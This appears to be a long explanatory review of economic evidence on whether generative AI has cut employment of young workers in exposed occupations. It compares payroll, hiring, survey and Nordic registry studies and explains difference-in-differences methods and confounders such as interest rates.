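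The study's best evidence that AI itself is involved is that young workers were hurt only in jobs where people hand whole tasks to Claude. It is hard to see why high interest rates, for example, would hurt them only there. But the index covers only one company's AI model, Claude, which also sorts the uses. The cause could also run the other way. If a firm stops hiring juniors to save money, its remaining staff may hand the juniors' tasks to AI. The occupation would then show fewer young workers and more whole tasks handed to AI, even though AI had not caused the hiring cut.

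### Textbook knowledge and experience

To explain why AI would hurt a 23-year-old and help a 45-year-old in the same occupation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people have written down, than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A new accountant knows the rules for depreciating a machine, which are in textbooks and in the text that language models learn from. An accountant with twenty years' experience also knows which client tends to forget invoices and when a figure looks wrong.

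Employers have traditionally hired beginners for routine work that a senior colleague can check, and beginners gained practical knowledge by doing it. If AI can do that work, firms have less reason to pay beginners. By this argument, AI also makes experienced workers more valuable, because they can check more work in a day.

To test the idea, the economists had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini model read descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score each from 1 to 10 on both kinds of knowledge. They averaged the scores for each occupation and compared employment growth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on textbook knowledge than in others. Among older workers, it grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on experience.

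Both results fit the argument, but the first is weak. Jobs that depend on textbook knowledge are mostly jobs for graduates, and once the economists control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the link between textbook knowledge and slower growth among young workers is no longer statistically significant. They can't tell whether AI is replacing what graduates learned or whether graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The link between experience and growth among older workers remains after the same adjustment.

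Experience also seems to protect workers less in occupations with few graduates, where the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs is visible up to the age of 30. A 29-year-old call-centre worker may have answered the same kinds of questions since their first year, and so have less practical knowledge that AI lacks than an engineer of the same age.

If the argument is right, employers will have a problem that they may not notice for years. A firm that hires few beginning accountants now will have fewer experienced ones to promote in the 2030s. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because a competitor could hire the people it paid to train.

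### Pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in the growth of base pay, after inflation, between jobs more and less exposed to AI or between age groups. When employers want fewer workers of some kind, those workers' pay should eventually fall, but so far it hasn't.

Average pay for young workers can rise even if nobody gets a raise, because when a firm stops hiring beginners, its remaining young staff have been there longer and earn more. The economists therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new recruits. Pay for those who stayed grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at every age. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear link with exposure. Older recruits to exposed jobs received slightly bigger pay increases than other older recruits.

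One explanation is that employers rarely cut pay and find it easier to hire fewer people. Another is that AI has opposite effects on pay that roughly cancel out. Automating the simple parts of a job leaves work that requires more skill and may pay better, while automating the difficult parts lets more people do the job and may lower pay.

Stable pay is also weak evidence against the idea that young people have lost interest in office work, since employers short of young applicants would have to offer more. Software development may be an exception, because pay for the youngest developers grew somewhat faster than pay for older ones after ChatGPT came out, though the difference has since narrowed.

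The data cover only base salary. They exclude bonuses, commission, overtime and company shares, which make up a large part of pay in many jobs exposed to AI. If an employer had halved a young analyst's bonus, these figures would not show it.

### What the sample leaves out

The firms in the study are larger than the average American firm, and very few have under ten employees. The sample overrepresents manufacturers and wholesalers and underrepresents shops, hotels and restaurants. It also overrepresents exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022, these occupations employed 51 percent of the men and 66 percent of the women in the ADP sample, but 31 and 38 percent in the national household survey. Even if exposed jobs had shrunk by 11 percent everywhere, young Americans would have lost about 4 percent of their jobs, compared with 6 percent in the sample.

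The study includes only firms that existed and remained ADP customers for the whole period. Employment at these firms grew by 6.3 percent, against 3.1 percent for all American payrolls. Start-ups founded after January 2021 are missing, so if young programmers have moved to them, the study counts those moves as job losses. The pattern is similar when the economists include every ADP customer, but few of ADP's customers are very small firms.

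About 30 percent of the records have no job title. The economists fill each gap with the worker's most recent earlier title or, if there isn't one, the next later title. This method affects the results more than they suggest. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth is down 12 percent with their method, 8 percent without the untitled records, and 7 percent when gaps are filled only with earlier titles.

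Using later job titles could exaggerate a recent fall in employment. If a firm hired someone in 2022 but recorded a title only in 2023, the method adds that person to the 2022 count. It can't yet add someone hired without a title in June 2026, because no later record exists. Employment in the least exposed fifths grows under all three methods, so the gap is real in these data, but it may be somewhat smaller than 19 percent.

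**National surveys.** The most serious difficulty is that the pattern is much weaker in data meant to represent the whole country. The economists compared their results with the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey far larger than the monthly one. In the ADP sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew 13.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, it grew 2.2 points less, with a margin of error running from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. Because that range includes zero, the survey alone would not have given reason to suspect a problem.

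The two sources agree about some industries. For each industry, the table shows growth in the most exposed jobs minus growth in the least exposed jobs, so a negative number means the most exposed jobs did worse.

| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share of young workers, survey | Difference in growth, ADP | Difference in growth, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | 34% | 22% | −23 points | −21 points |
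| Trade, transport and utilities | 18% | 21% | −11 points | −5 points |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8 points | −2 points |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | 23% | 20% | −4 points | +6 points |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7 points | +25 points |

In office industries such as banking, law and software, the two sources show almost the same large gap. This is good evidence that the ADP result for these industries doesn't just reflect which companies use ADP. But these industries employ about a third of the young workers in the ADP sample and just over a fifth of those nationwide, which makes the overall ADP gap larger.

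The difference is largest in schools, hospitals and government. In the survey, young people's employment in these sectors grew quickly in exposed jobs and shrank in the least exposed ones. A change in method explains part of this. In 2024 the Census Bureau revised its immigration estimates, which changed how much weight each respondent gets, and it advised against comparing total numbers of workers across years. Counting respondents without weights cuts the 25-point advantage for exposed jobs to 11 points and raises the national gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far short of 13.2.

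Both sources could also be right. Young office workers whom ADP's customers no longer hire may be finding similar jobs at hospitals, universities and public agencies, few of which are in the sample. In that case, the payroll records show a real decline among ADP's customers, but the national decline in entry-level jobs is smaller.

The comparison stops in 2024. Since then, the ADP gap between the most and least AI-exposed fifths has widened from 13 to about 20 points. Other economists can't check the newer figures directly, because ADP's individual records are private and the lab publishes only totals by occupation. ADP is also a corporate member of the lab and has the right to review the paper for confidential information.

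## What do hiring records, company data and other countries show?

Like ADP's payroll records, US government records, online résumés and Swedish tax records show young people losing ground in jobs exposed to AI, but the losses are smaller than ADP's 19 percent. Slower hiring accounts for most of the loss. Researchers disagree more about whether the employers that use AI are the ones hiring fewer beginners. The best-designed American study found that they are, while research in Denmark found that they are not.

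### Government records of hiring

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) follows people aged 22 to 24 in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the US Census Bureau compiles from reports that nearly all private employers must file. Its results therefore don't depend on which employers buy payroll services from ADP. The indicators give a worker's industry but not their occupation, so Tucker ranked each industry in each state by how exposed its work is to AI.

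Employers in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI began hiring fewer young people as soon as ChatGPT appeared. Over the next ten quarters, young workers' employment in those industries fell by 12 percent, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. The pattern holds in most sectors of the economy, so a slump in technology firms can't explain all of it.

The hiring rate had mostly recovered by early 2025, but a hiring rate can recover while employment stays lower. Suppose an industry has 100 young workers and hires 30 a year. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 26 a year, its hiring rate is again about 30 percent, but it employs 12 fewer young people.

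Few employers had done anything with ChatGPT by early 2023, so the immediate drop in employment suggests that another cause was already at work, or that employers cut back in expectation of what AI would do. Tucker also compared young workers with older ones in the same industries and found that some of the trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic. Tucker estimates that the Fed's interest-rate policy could account for up to a quarter of the fall in employment. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, add that similar relative declines followed the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions, when there was no generative AI.

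Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, looked for the same slowdown in the monthly household survey. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), they scored each occupation's exposure by what people do with AI as well as by what it could do. Tasks that people hand over to Claude count in full, tasks they do with its help count half, and tasks they don't use it for count zero. They found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in exposed occupations. But people aged 22 to 25 were about 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a new job in an exposed occupation. That result is only just statistically significant, and the hiring boom of 2022 makes the fall look larger.

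Fairlie and Wu found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, but they list Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) among the studies that find sizeable declines in exposed occupations.

### What "no effect" can hide

Several studies that compare whole occupations find no clear loss of jobs, and Meng and Chen asked how large a loss such studies could miss. American workers spend roughly 4 to 6 percent of their working hours using generative AI, and say that it saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If employers used all the saved time to cut staff, they would need about 2 percent fewer workers, or 2 to 4 million fewer.

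Meng and Chen then reworked two earlier comparisons based on the household survey, including one by the Yale Budget Lab. Each hour spent on AI saves about 0.36 hours, so if employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.36 percent for each 1 percent of work time spent on AI. The Budget Lab comparison is compatible with a fall of up to 0.39 percent, so it can't rule out that employers have already done this.

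The calculation assumes that all exposed occupations respond in the same way and that AI use rises in proportion to exposure. Meng and Chen also chose some of their methods after seeing the results. The calculation shows that the lack of a visible effect in the household survey is weak evidence against an effect of a few million jobs, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost a job.

### Unemployment claims in California

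Most states require people applying for unemployment benefits to name their previous occupation. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorted the state's claims by how exposed each claimant's old occupation was to AI.

Claims from the most exposed occupations have moved roughly in parallel with those from other occupations since ChatGPT appeared, and had not surged by May 2026. They made up 27.8 percent of all claims in 2017–19 and 30.3 percent in 2023–25, a difference that is not statistically significant.

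Unemployment claims rose in some smaller groups. Among college graduates, claims from occupations highly exposed to AI rose after ChatGPT's release and were still high in May 2026, while claims from the least exposed occupations hardly changed. Claims from exposed occupations also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area, and across California in information and professional services. All of these groups include many technology workers, and technology firms were laying off people after hiring too many during the pandemic. Hyman and colleagues think this overhiring explains the early layoffs better than those of 2025 and 2026, but they don't claim to have shown that AI caused either.

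Claims data also miss most of the people this debate is about, because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits. So if employers are cutting junior posts by not refilling them, the Californian figures could stay flat indefinitely.

### Companies that adopt AI

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in an occupation, not whether an employer uses it. A more direct test is to compare companies that have adopted AI with companies that haven't.

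*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. A firm counted as an adopter once it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its own work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up under 4 percent of the firms, but they were large and had about 16 percent of the jobs.

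Junior employment followed the same path at both kinds of firm from 2015 to 2022, then began to fall at the adopters in early 2023. Six quarters later it was about 9 percent lower than at the other firms. Senior employment kept growing. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside each firm. Relative to senior employment, junior employment fell about 9 percent at the adopters compared with the other firms. A bad year for the whole company can't produce that gap, because it would affect both groups.

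Most of the loss came from slower hiring. Adopters dismissed or lost fewer juniors than other firms did, but this offset only part of the hiring slowdown. After 2023, their advertisements for junior posts also became less likely to include tasks that AI does well.

The fall began before most of these firms had advertised for anyone to install AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. In that case, some of the lost jobs could come back if managers have overestimated the technology.

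Company spending data, by contrast, link AI adoption to job growth. Ramp, which manages business expenses, and the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs matched payments to AI suppliers with staff numbers at more than 21,000 US firms from early 2021 to early 2026. Entry-level staff numbers grew by 12 percent at the firms that invested most in AI, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Total employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after adoption, according to SIEPR. But Ramp's customers include an unusually large share of technology firms, and a start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire people at the same time without one causing the other.

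### Why adopters differ from other firms

Bharat Chandar, one of the economists behind the ADP study, and Bouke Klein Teeselink examined such comparisons in *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise the four problems the pair found, which don't all push the result in the same direction.

1. **Firms choose whether to adopt.** A growing firm has money for new tools and also hires more people. AI can then seem to create jobs, or its harm can disappear behind growth that would have happened anyway.
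2. **Adoption is hard to observe.** If an accountant uses a private ChatGPT account at work, the employer will look like a non-adopter. Errors of this kind usually make the two groups look more alike than they are.
3. **Firms act on expectations.** An insurer that freezes junior hiring in 2024 because it plans to install AI in 2026 is a non-adopter throughout the freeze.
4. **Adopters affect other firms.** If an adopter wins customers from a competitor, the competitor may be the one that stops hiring. Or graduates whom the adopter turns down may find work at the competitor, in which case the gap between the two firms overstates the jobs lost.

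### An experiment with a coding assistant

Raymond and Dillon (2026) avoided the first problem in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as programmers type and answers questions about existing code. Its business version came out in January 2023. All 5,414 multinational companies in the study already used GitHub to store and check their code, and they employed 38 percent of America's programmers.

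At a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff have to approve a tool like Copilot before programmers can install it, and it is easiest to get them together when the company's existing GitHub contract is due for review. The companies had set their review dates before Copilot existed, so whether a review fell in early 2023 or a year later was close to random and had nothing to do with how fast the company was growing.

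One year after a review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting for a review, and their technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower. Raymond and Dillon attribute the whole fall to the roughly one-fifth of reviewed companies that adopted Copilot because of the review. They estimate that Copilot cut technical hiring at these companies by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39.

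The loss fell almost entirely on beginners who would have spent most of their time writing code. Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by about 40 percent, while companies hired as many experienced engineers as before. The experienced engineers they hired had about 1.3 more years of experience than earlier hires and were more likely to hold a master's degree or doctorate. The companies did not move the work abroad, since hiring in India slowed at least as much as at home.

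Separations didn't change, and neither did the total number of technical staff. If a company of 8,000 people hires 16 fewer technical workers each quarter, the drop is nearly a third of its technical openings but only 0.2 percent of its workforce, too little to notice in a year.

Two checks support the result. Contract reviews before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff. A budget squeeze at review time would probably have affected hiring in both cases. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but a finding that Copilot reduces jobs for beginners is unlikely to help sell it.

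Raymond and Dillon also estimate that at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 stemmed from causes common to Copilot adopters and non-adopters, not from AI. At companies that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 percent in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Early adopters had been hiring more people before Copilot's launch, so simply comparing them with other companies would understate the harm to hiring. The same bias may explain why the Ramp figures look so good.

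The study covers only one product, one kind of work and large companies, and the junior programmers those companies turned away may have found jobs at smaller ones. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. Current AI agents can finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the effect today could well be larger. Programming is also the work for which AI is most useful, so the figure is a poor guide to law or marketing.

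Total programmer employment shows little of this. *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), by Leland Crane and Paul Soto of the Federal Reserve, found that jobs in coding-heavy occupations were still growing, but more slowly, according to SIEPR. But the total doesn't show whether jobs shifted from beginners to experienced staff.

### Denmark

Denmark keeps monthly records of every employee's pay, hours and occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked these records to a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, at 7,000 workplaces. They could see which employers encouraged staff to use chatbots and what happened to jobs there through December 2024.

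Early-career employment also fell in Denmark, in occupations including software development, customer support, law and marketing. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. Total hours, hiring and departures didn't differ between the two groups either, even where the employer had also bought a chatbot and trained employees to use it.

Early-career workers held about 8 percent of the jobs in October 2022, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points over the next two years. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out that encouraging chatbot use cut the share at a workplace by more than 0.33 points. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged it, so this could have lowered the national share by at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, which is less than a quarter of the fall.

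The comparison is between more AI use and less, though, because about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer did nothing to promote them. It would also miss employers who stopped hiring beginners in expectation of AI, which Humlum and Vestergaard mention as a possible explanation. The data stop six months before the ADP gap began its latest widening, so they are good evidence that chatbots did not cause most of the early fall in young people's jobs but provide little evidence about 2026.

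### Sweden, Finland and Britain

Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues used Swedish tax records, which list everyone on every employer's payroll each month. They compared occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same employer, so a company-wide hiring freeze wouldn't affect the result. By the first half of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5 percent relative to the others. People aged 31 to 49 were unaffected.

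This is much smaller than the 19 percent in the ADP data, but close to the 5.3 log points that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for the most exposed fifth when they too compared jobs within firms. The Swedish figure is far more precise, with a margin of error of about half a point, because it covers the whole workforce. Most of the change again came from hiring. Departures changed only a quarter as much as hires, even though Swedish employers generally have to dismiss their newest staff first, which leaves young employees less protected there than elsewhere.

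Payroll administrators, receptionists and customer service agents are among the young workers in Sweden most exposed to AI. Overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic doesn't easily explain why employers would now want fewer of them.

Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen found no comparable fall in Finland, using a similar design and records for the whole population. Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted the Swedish data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and applied the Finnish exposure measure, but the Swedish decline barely changed. They suggest that Finnish vocational training may steer young people into less exposed work, or that Finnish employers use AI less, but they haven't tested either idea.

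Klein Teeselink's study of Britain found that hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI had slowed there too. SIEPR notes that these declines began in 2022, when AI could do very little, which makes other causes more plausible for the early decline.

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* that European firms that adopted AI raised their output per worker by 4 percent without any loss of jobs. The study counted all staff together, so it is only weak evidence about beginners.

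### Did interest rates differ enough to tell?

If young people's jobs had declined only in countries that raised interest rates, or only where firms had hired too many people, that would be evidence against AI as the cause. But these countries all raised rates at nearly the same time, so comparing them does little to separate the effect of rates from that of AI. The Bank of England started in December 2021, the Fed in March 2022, Sweden's Riksbank in April and the European Central Bank in July. Denmark follows the ECB because it ties its currency to the euro.

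Sweden and Finland make the most useful comparison. Interest rates rose to about 4 percent in both countries, but young people lost ground in jobs exposed to AI only in Sweden. Higher rates therefore can't fully explain the Swedish result, unless employers there are much more sensitive to them. AI doesn't explain the difference well either, since about a quarter of firms in each country reported using it in 2024, according to the EU's statistics office.

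Sweden's first rate rise came seven months before ChatGPT's release, which also let Lodefalk and colleagues examine the two events separately. Among 4.6 million job advertisements, those for occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 12 percent relative to others after the rate rise. The further fall after ChatGPT was too small to distinguish from chance, so the general decline in vacancies came before ChatGPT. But they also found that exposed occupations are no more sensitive to interest rates than others, so it is unclear why their advertisements fell further. The advertisements neither support nor contradict the separate finding that the share of young recruits declined within each employer.

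Japan would be a better test than any of these countries because its central bank kept its main interest rate below zero until March 2024. If young Japanese workers' employment in AI-exposed jobs had also weakened by then, higher domestic rates could not have been the reason.

### What workers and managers report

In Jeffrey Dixon's August 2026 survey, about 3 percent of US workers said they had lost a job to AI. In a labour force of about 170 million, that would be around 5 million people. Losses on that scale could have escaped the official statistics. Spread over the 45 months since ChatGPT's release, they come to about 110,000 a month, while around 5 million Americans leave their jobs each month for all reasons.

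The figure could still be much too high. Employers seldom tell people exactly why they are being dismissed, and someone who has read about AI layoffs for a year may suspect AI. Some people also answer any survey carelessly, so if the true share were 1 percent, a survey could easily find 3. But the figure leaves out people who were not hired because of AI, since they can't know that this happened. The survey by Hartley and colleagues also found that workers expect far worse than they report.

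Managers report even less effect. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that only 2 percent of the US firms that use AI had reduced employment because of it. In the Census Bureau's regular survey, about 5 percent of firms report any effect of AI on employment, and as many report gains as losses.

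These percentages count firms rather than jobs, so a corner shop counts as much as a bank, and the firms that use AI most are large. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters were under 4 percent of firms but had 16 percent of the jobs. Executives may also not notice the change. The typical company that took up Copilot hired 16 fewer people a quarter, out of a staff of thousands, and a manager there could truthfully say that nobody had lost their job to AI. Bonney and colleagues found falling employment at firms that had invested in AI and built it into their operations, but not at firms where workers only used it for their own tasks. The Danish study mostly measures the second kind of use, which may be one reason it found no effect.

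### Layoffs blamed on AI

Some companies say they are cutting jobs because of AI. The recruitment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts in the United States and the reasons employers give. In 2025, employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million announced cuts, or less than 5 percent. Those 55,000 cuts are fewer than the number of people American employers dismiss on an average working day. The share has since grown, and SIEPR cites a June 2026 news report that AI had become the most common stated reason.

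Companies that blame AI for layoffs may have other reasons, and blaming AI makes them look better than admitting they over-hired. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. Marc Andreessen calls AI the "silver bullet excuse" for companies that he thinks are 75 percent overstaffed. Both have a lot of money in AI and good reason to deny that it puts people out of work. But SIEPR's researchers also think that many of these cuts have other causes, such as over-hiring in the pandemic.

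Some firms also cut staff to pay for AI. If a company dismisses 1,000 people who each cost it $200,000 a year, it frees $200 million a year for chips and data centres. AI is then the reason for the layoffs, even if it can't do any of the work. If the investment boom ended, the company might be able to afford those jobs again.

Hyman and colleagues tested whether their Californian data would pick up such layoffs. They checked benefit claims after the planned dates of "AI-driven" mass layoffs that six large employers had announced between March 2024 and April 2025. About 58 percent of the affected workers claimed benefits within ten weeks, according to TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker finds no statewide layoff surge*. So the tracker can detect large layoffs of exposed workers, and the flat statewide total means there haven't been many. But the test can't show that AI caused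 these six layoffs, since the workers would have claimed benefits whatever the reason.

Layoff announcements can also understate AI's effect. Human resources executives say the effect is clearest in jobs they merge or leave unfilled, and companies don't usually announce that they hired fewer graduates. Counts of AI layoffs therefore probably miss most of the jobs lost to AI, while including many lost for other reasons.

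### The studies compared

| Study | Where and when | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker | US, to mid-2025 | More and less exposed industries | Employment at ages 22–24 down 12% | Some trends shifted around the start of the pandemic |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | US, since 2022 | Job starts in exposed occupations, against 2022 | Down about 14% at ages 22–25 | Small survey; 2022 was an unusually good year |
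| Hyman and colleagues | California, 2019 to May 2026 | Benefit claims by exposure of old job | No rise statewide; higher among graduates and in the Bay Area | Misses people who were never hired |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US, 2015–2025 | Firms that advertise for AI staff, and others | Junior employment down about 9% | Firms choose whether to adopt |
| Ramp and Revelio Labs, in OPB | US, 2021 to early 2026 | Firms by spending on AI | Entry-level staff up 12% at the biggest spenders | Growing firms buy more AI |
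| Raymond and Dillon | Multinationals, 2021 to June 2025 | Earlier and later contract reviews | Junior software engineer hiring down about 40% | One tool, large companies only |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, to December 2024 | Workplaces that encourage chatbots, and others | No difference in early-career jobs | Staff elsewhere use chatbots too |
| Lodefalk and colleagues | Sweden, to mid-2025 | Occupations within the same employer | Employment at ages 22–25 down 5.5% | Measures exposure, not use |
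| Kauhanen and Rouvinen | Finland, since ChatGPT | Similar to the Swedish study | No comparable fall | Nobody has explained the contrast with Sweden |
| Klein Teeselink | Britain, from 2022 | More and less exposed work | Less hiring of young people | Decline began before AI could do much |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | European firms | Firms that adopt AI, and others | No fall in total employment | Counts beginners and experienced staff together |

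## How do economists separate AI from other causes?

Economists estimate what would have happened without AI by using workers whom it should hardly affect as a comparison group. They compare young people's employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. But these occupations differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. Accountants and programmers are more likely than hotel cleaners or plumbers to have degrees, to work from home and to work for technology or finance companies.

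### The basic comparison

Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employed 100 young people in November 2022, and by June 2026 the exposed occupations employ 90 and the others 108. Because the rest of the economy also changed over this period, economists use the less exposed group to estimate how exposed employment would have changed without AI. If it would also have grown by 8 percent, the effect of AI is −10 minus 8, or −18 percentage points. This method is called difference-in-differences.

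This comparison assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, which is known as the parallel trends assumption. If exposed occupations would have shrunk by 6 percent anyway, perhaps because software companies were cutting back, AI's true effect is only −4 points. No data can prove the assumption, because it is about something that never happened, so economists can only look for signs that it is false.

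The most important sign that something other than AI is responsible is a pre-trend, a gap that was already growing before the supposed cause appeared. To find one, researchers repeat the comparison for every month or quarter and measure each gap against the last one before ChatGPT's release. In Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), three New York Fed economists write that if AI is having an effect, the gap should stay close to zero before the release, then open at some point afterwards and persist. A gap that kept growing would be stronger evidence.

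### Older workers as a check

A general fall in demand for office work should hurt experienced staff as well as beginners, so economists repeat the comparison for older age groups. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, young workers' employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. Among people aged 35 to 40, employment growth was almost identical in the two fifths, so a general fall in demand can't explain the pattern.

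This check doesn't catch causes that affect only beginners. Iscenko and Curto Millet give an extreme example in *Looking for the Ladder*, where an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For a year, employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone of any age. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues replace the people who age out.

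### Adding controls

Economists use controls to compare like with like. To control for education, Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort about 600 occupations into five groups by the share of workers with degrees, and within each group compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Roughly, they compare accountants with nurses instead of with hotel cleaners. They do the same for sensitivity to interest rates and for remote work.

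The table shows how each control changes the gap for workers aged 22 to 25. The range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Control | Gap between most and least exposed fifths | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work, from job advertisements | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Remote work, from the tasks in each job | −17.3 points | −25 to −9 |
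| Education | −9.1 points | −20 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote work and education | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

With all three controls, the gap is less than half its original size and no longer statistically significant. But the range of uncertainty also includes the original 17.9 points, so this is not evidence that AI had no effect. Adding controls leaves fewer comparable occupations, which makes every estimate less certain.

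These figures come from firms that have been in the payroll data since 2018. For the larger group of firms present since 2021, the gap is 19.3 points without controls, 5.9 when controlling for education and 5.1 with all three controls.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

The payroll data have a clear pre-trend. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office workers kept their jobs in the pandemic more often than cleaners and cooks did. It then fell back to its old level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the fall were only the pandemic boom fading, it would have stopped at the old level.

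That argument is reasonable, but the speed of the fall weakens it. The loss was 13 points in the 29 months before ChatGPT and 17 points in the 43 months after it, or about 0.4 points a month in both periods. Extending the earlier decline in a straight line would have predicted roughly today's gap. The case that AI caused the later decline therefore depends on assuming that the earlier one would have stopped without AI, which nobody can observe.

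In other data, the downturn starts in early 2022. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment-benefit claims to estimate workers' risk of claiming in each of 22 broad occupational groups. That risk is usually much lower in AI-exposed occupations than in jobs such as construction. The gap narrowed sharply from early 2022, and it did not keep narrowing after ChatGPT came out.

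Benefit claims leave out most new graduates, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had, and this decline also began before ChatGPT's release. They also got fewer well-paid jobs, which suggests the job market for graduates had weakened generally.

Earlier AI tools are an unlikely explanation. GitHub Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, but it helped only programmers, and unemployment risk also rose for office and administrative staff. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that casts doubt on another explanation, that employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do concluded that it could automate more office work than they had thought, but didn't change their hiring plans.

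None of this rules out a later effect. The economist David Deming writes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that only 5.4 percent of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024. He thinks a better starting date for AI's effect is May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that carries out programming tasks on its own. The payroll gap has widened since then. SIEPR also notes that in an earlier version of the Stanford study with extra controls, the decline was not notable until 2024, when AI was a more plausible cause.

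Some other cause could therefore have started the decline, and AI could have prolonged it. Comparisons that use ChatGPT's release as the dividing line can't separate the two causes.

### Higher interest rates

The Fed began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and took them from near zero to above 5 percent by mid-2023. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, think this explains most of the early decline in young workers' employment. Job ads in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then dropped sharply. Fewer ads in spring would mean fewer young employees by winter, as people left and employers didn't replace them.

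Companies also had little time to replace anyone with AI before much of the decline happened. Almost half of the fall in the number of young programmers and customer service staff up to mid-2025 had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let other companies build ChatGPT into their own software in March 2023, and it didn't sell a corporate version until that August.

The two economists also explain why higher interest rates might hurt AI-exposed occupations most. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth work in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. They argue that these industries react strongly to the cost of capital. Google benefits if people believe that AI is harmless, but anyone with the same job-advertisement data can check the dates.

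Iscenko and Curto Millet suggested that the Stanford team test for this with a published measure of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. By that measure, occupations exposed to AI are on the whole less sensitive than others, because the most sensitive include construction jobs. Controlling for this sensitivity left the gap at 17.8 points. But the measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so the control would miss the effect if the 2022 rate rises hit software companies and banks unusually hard.

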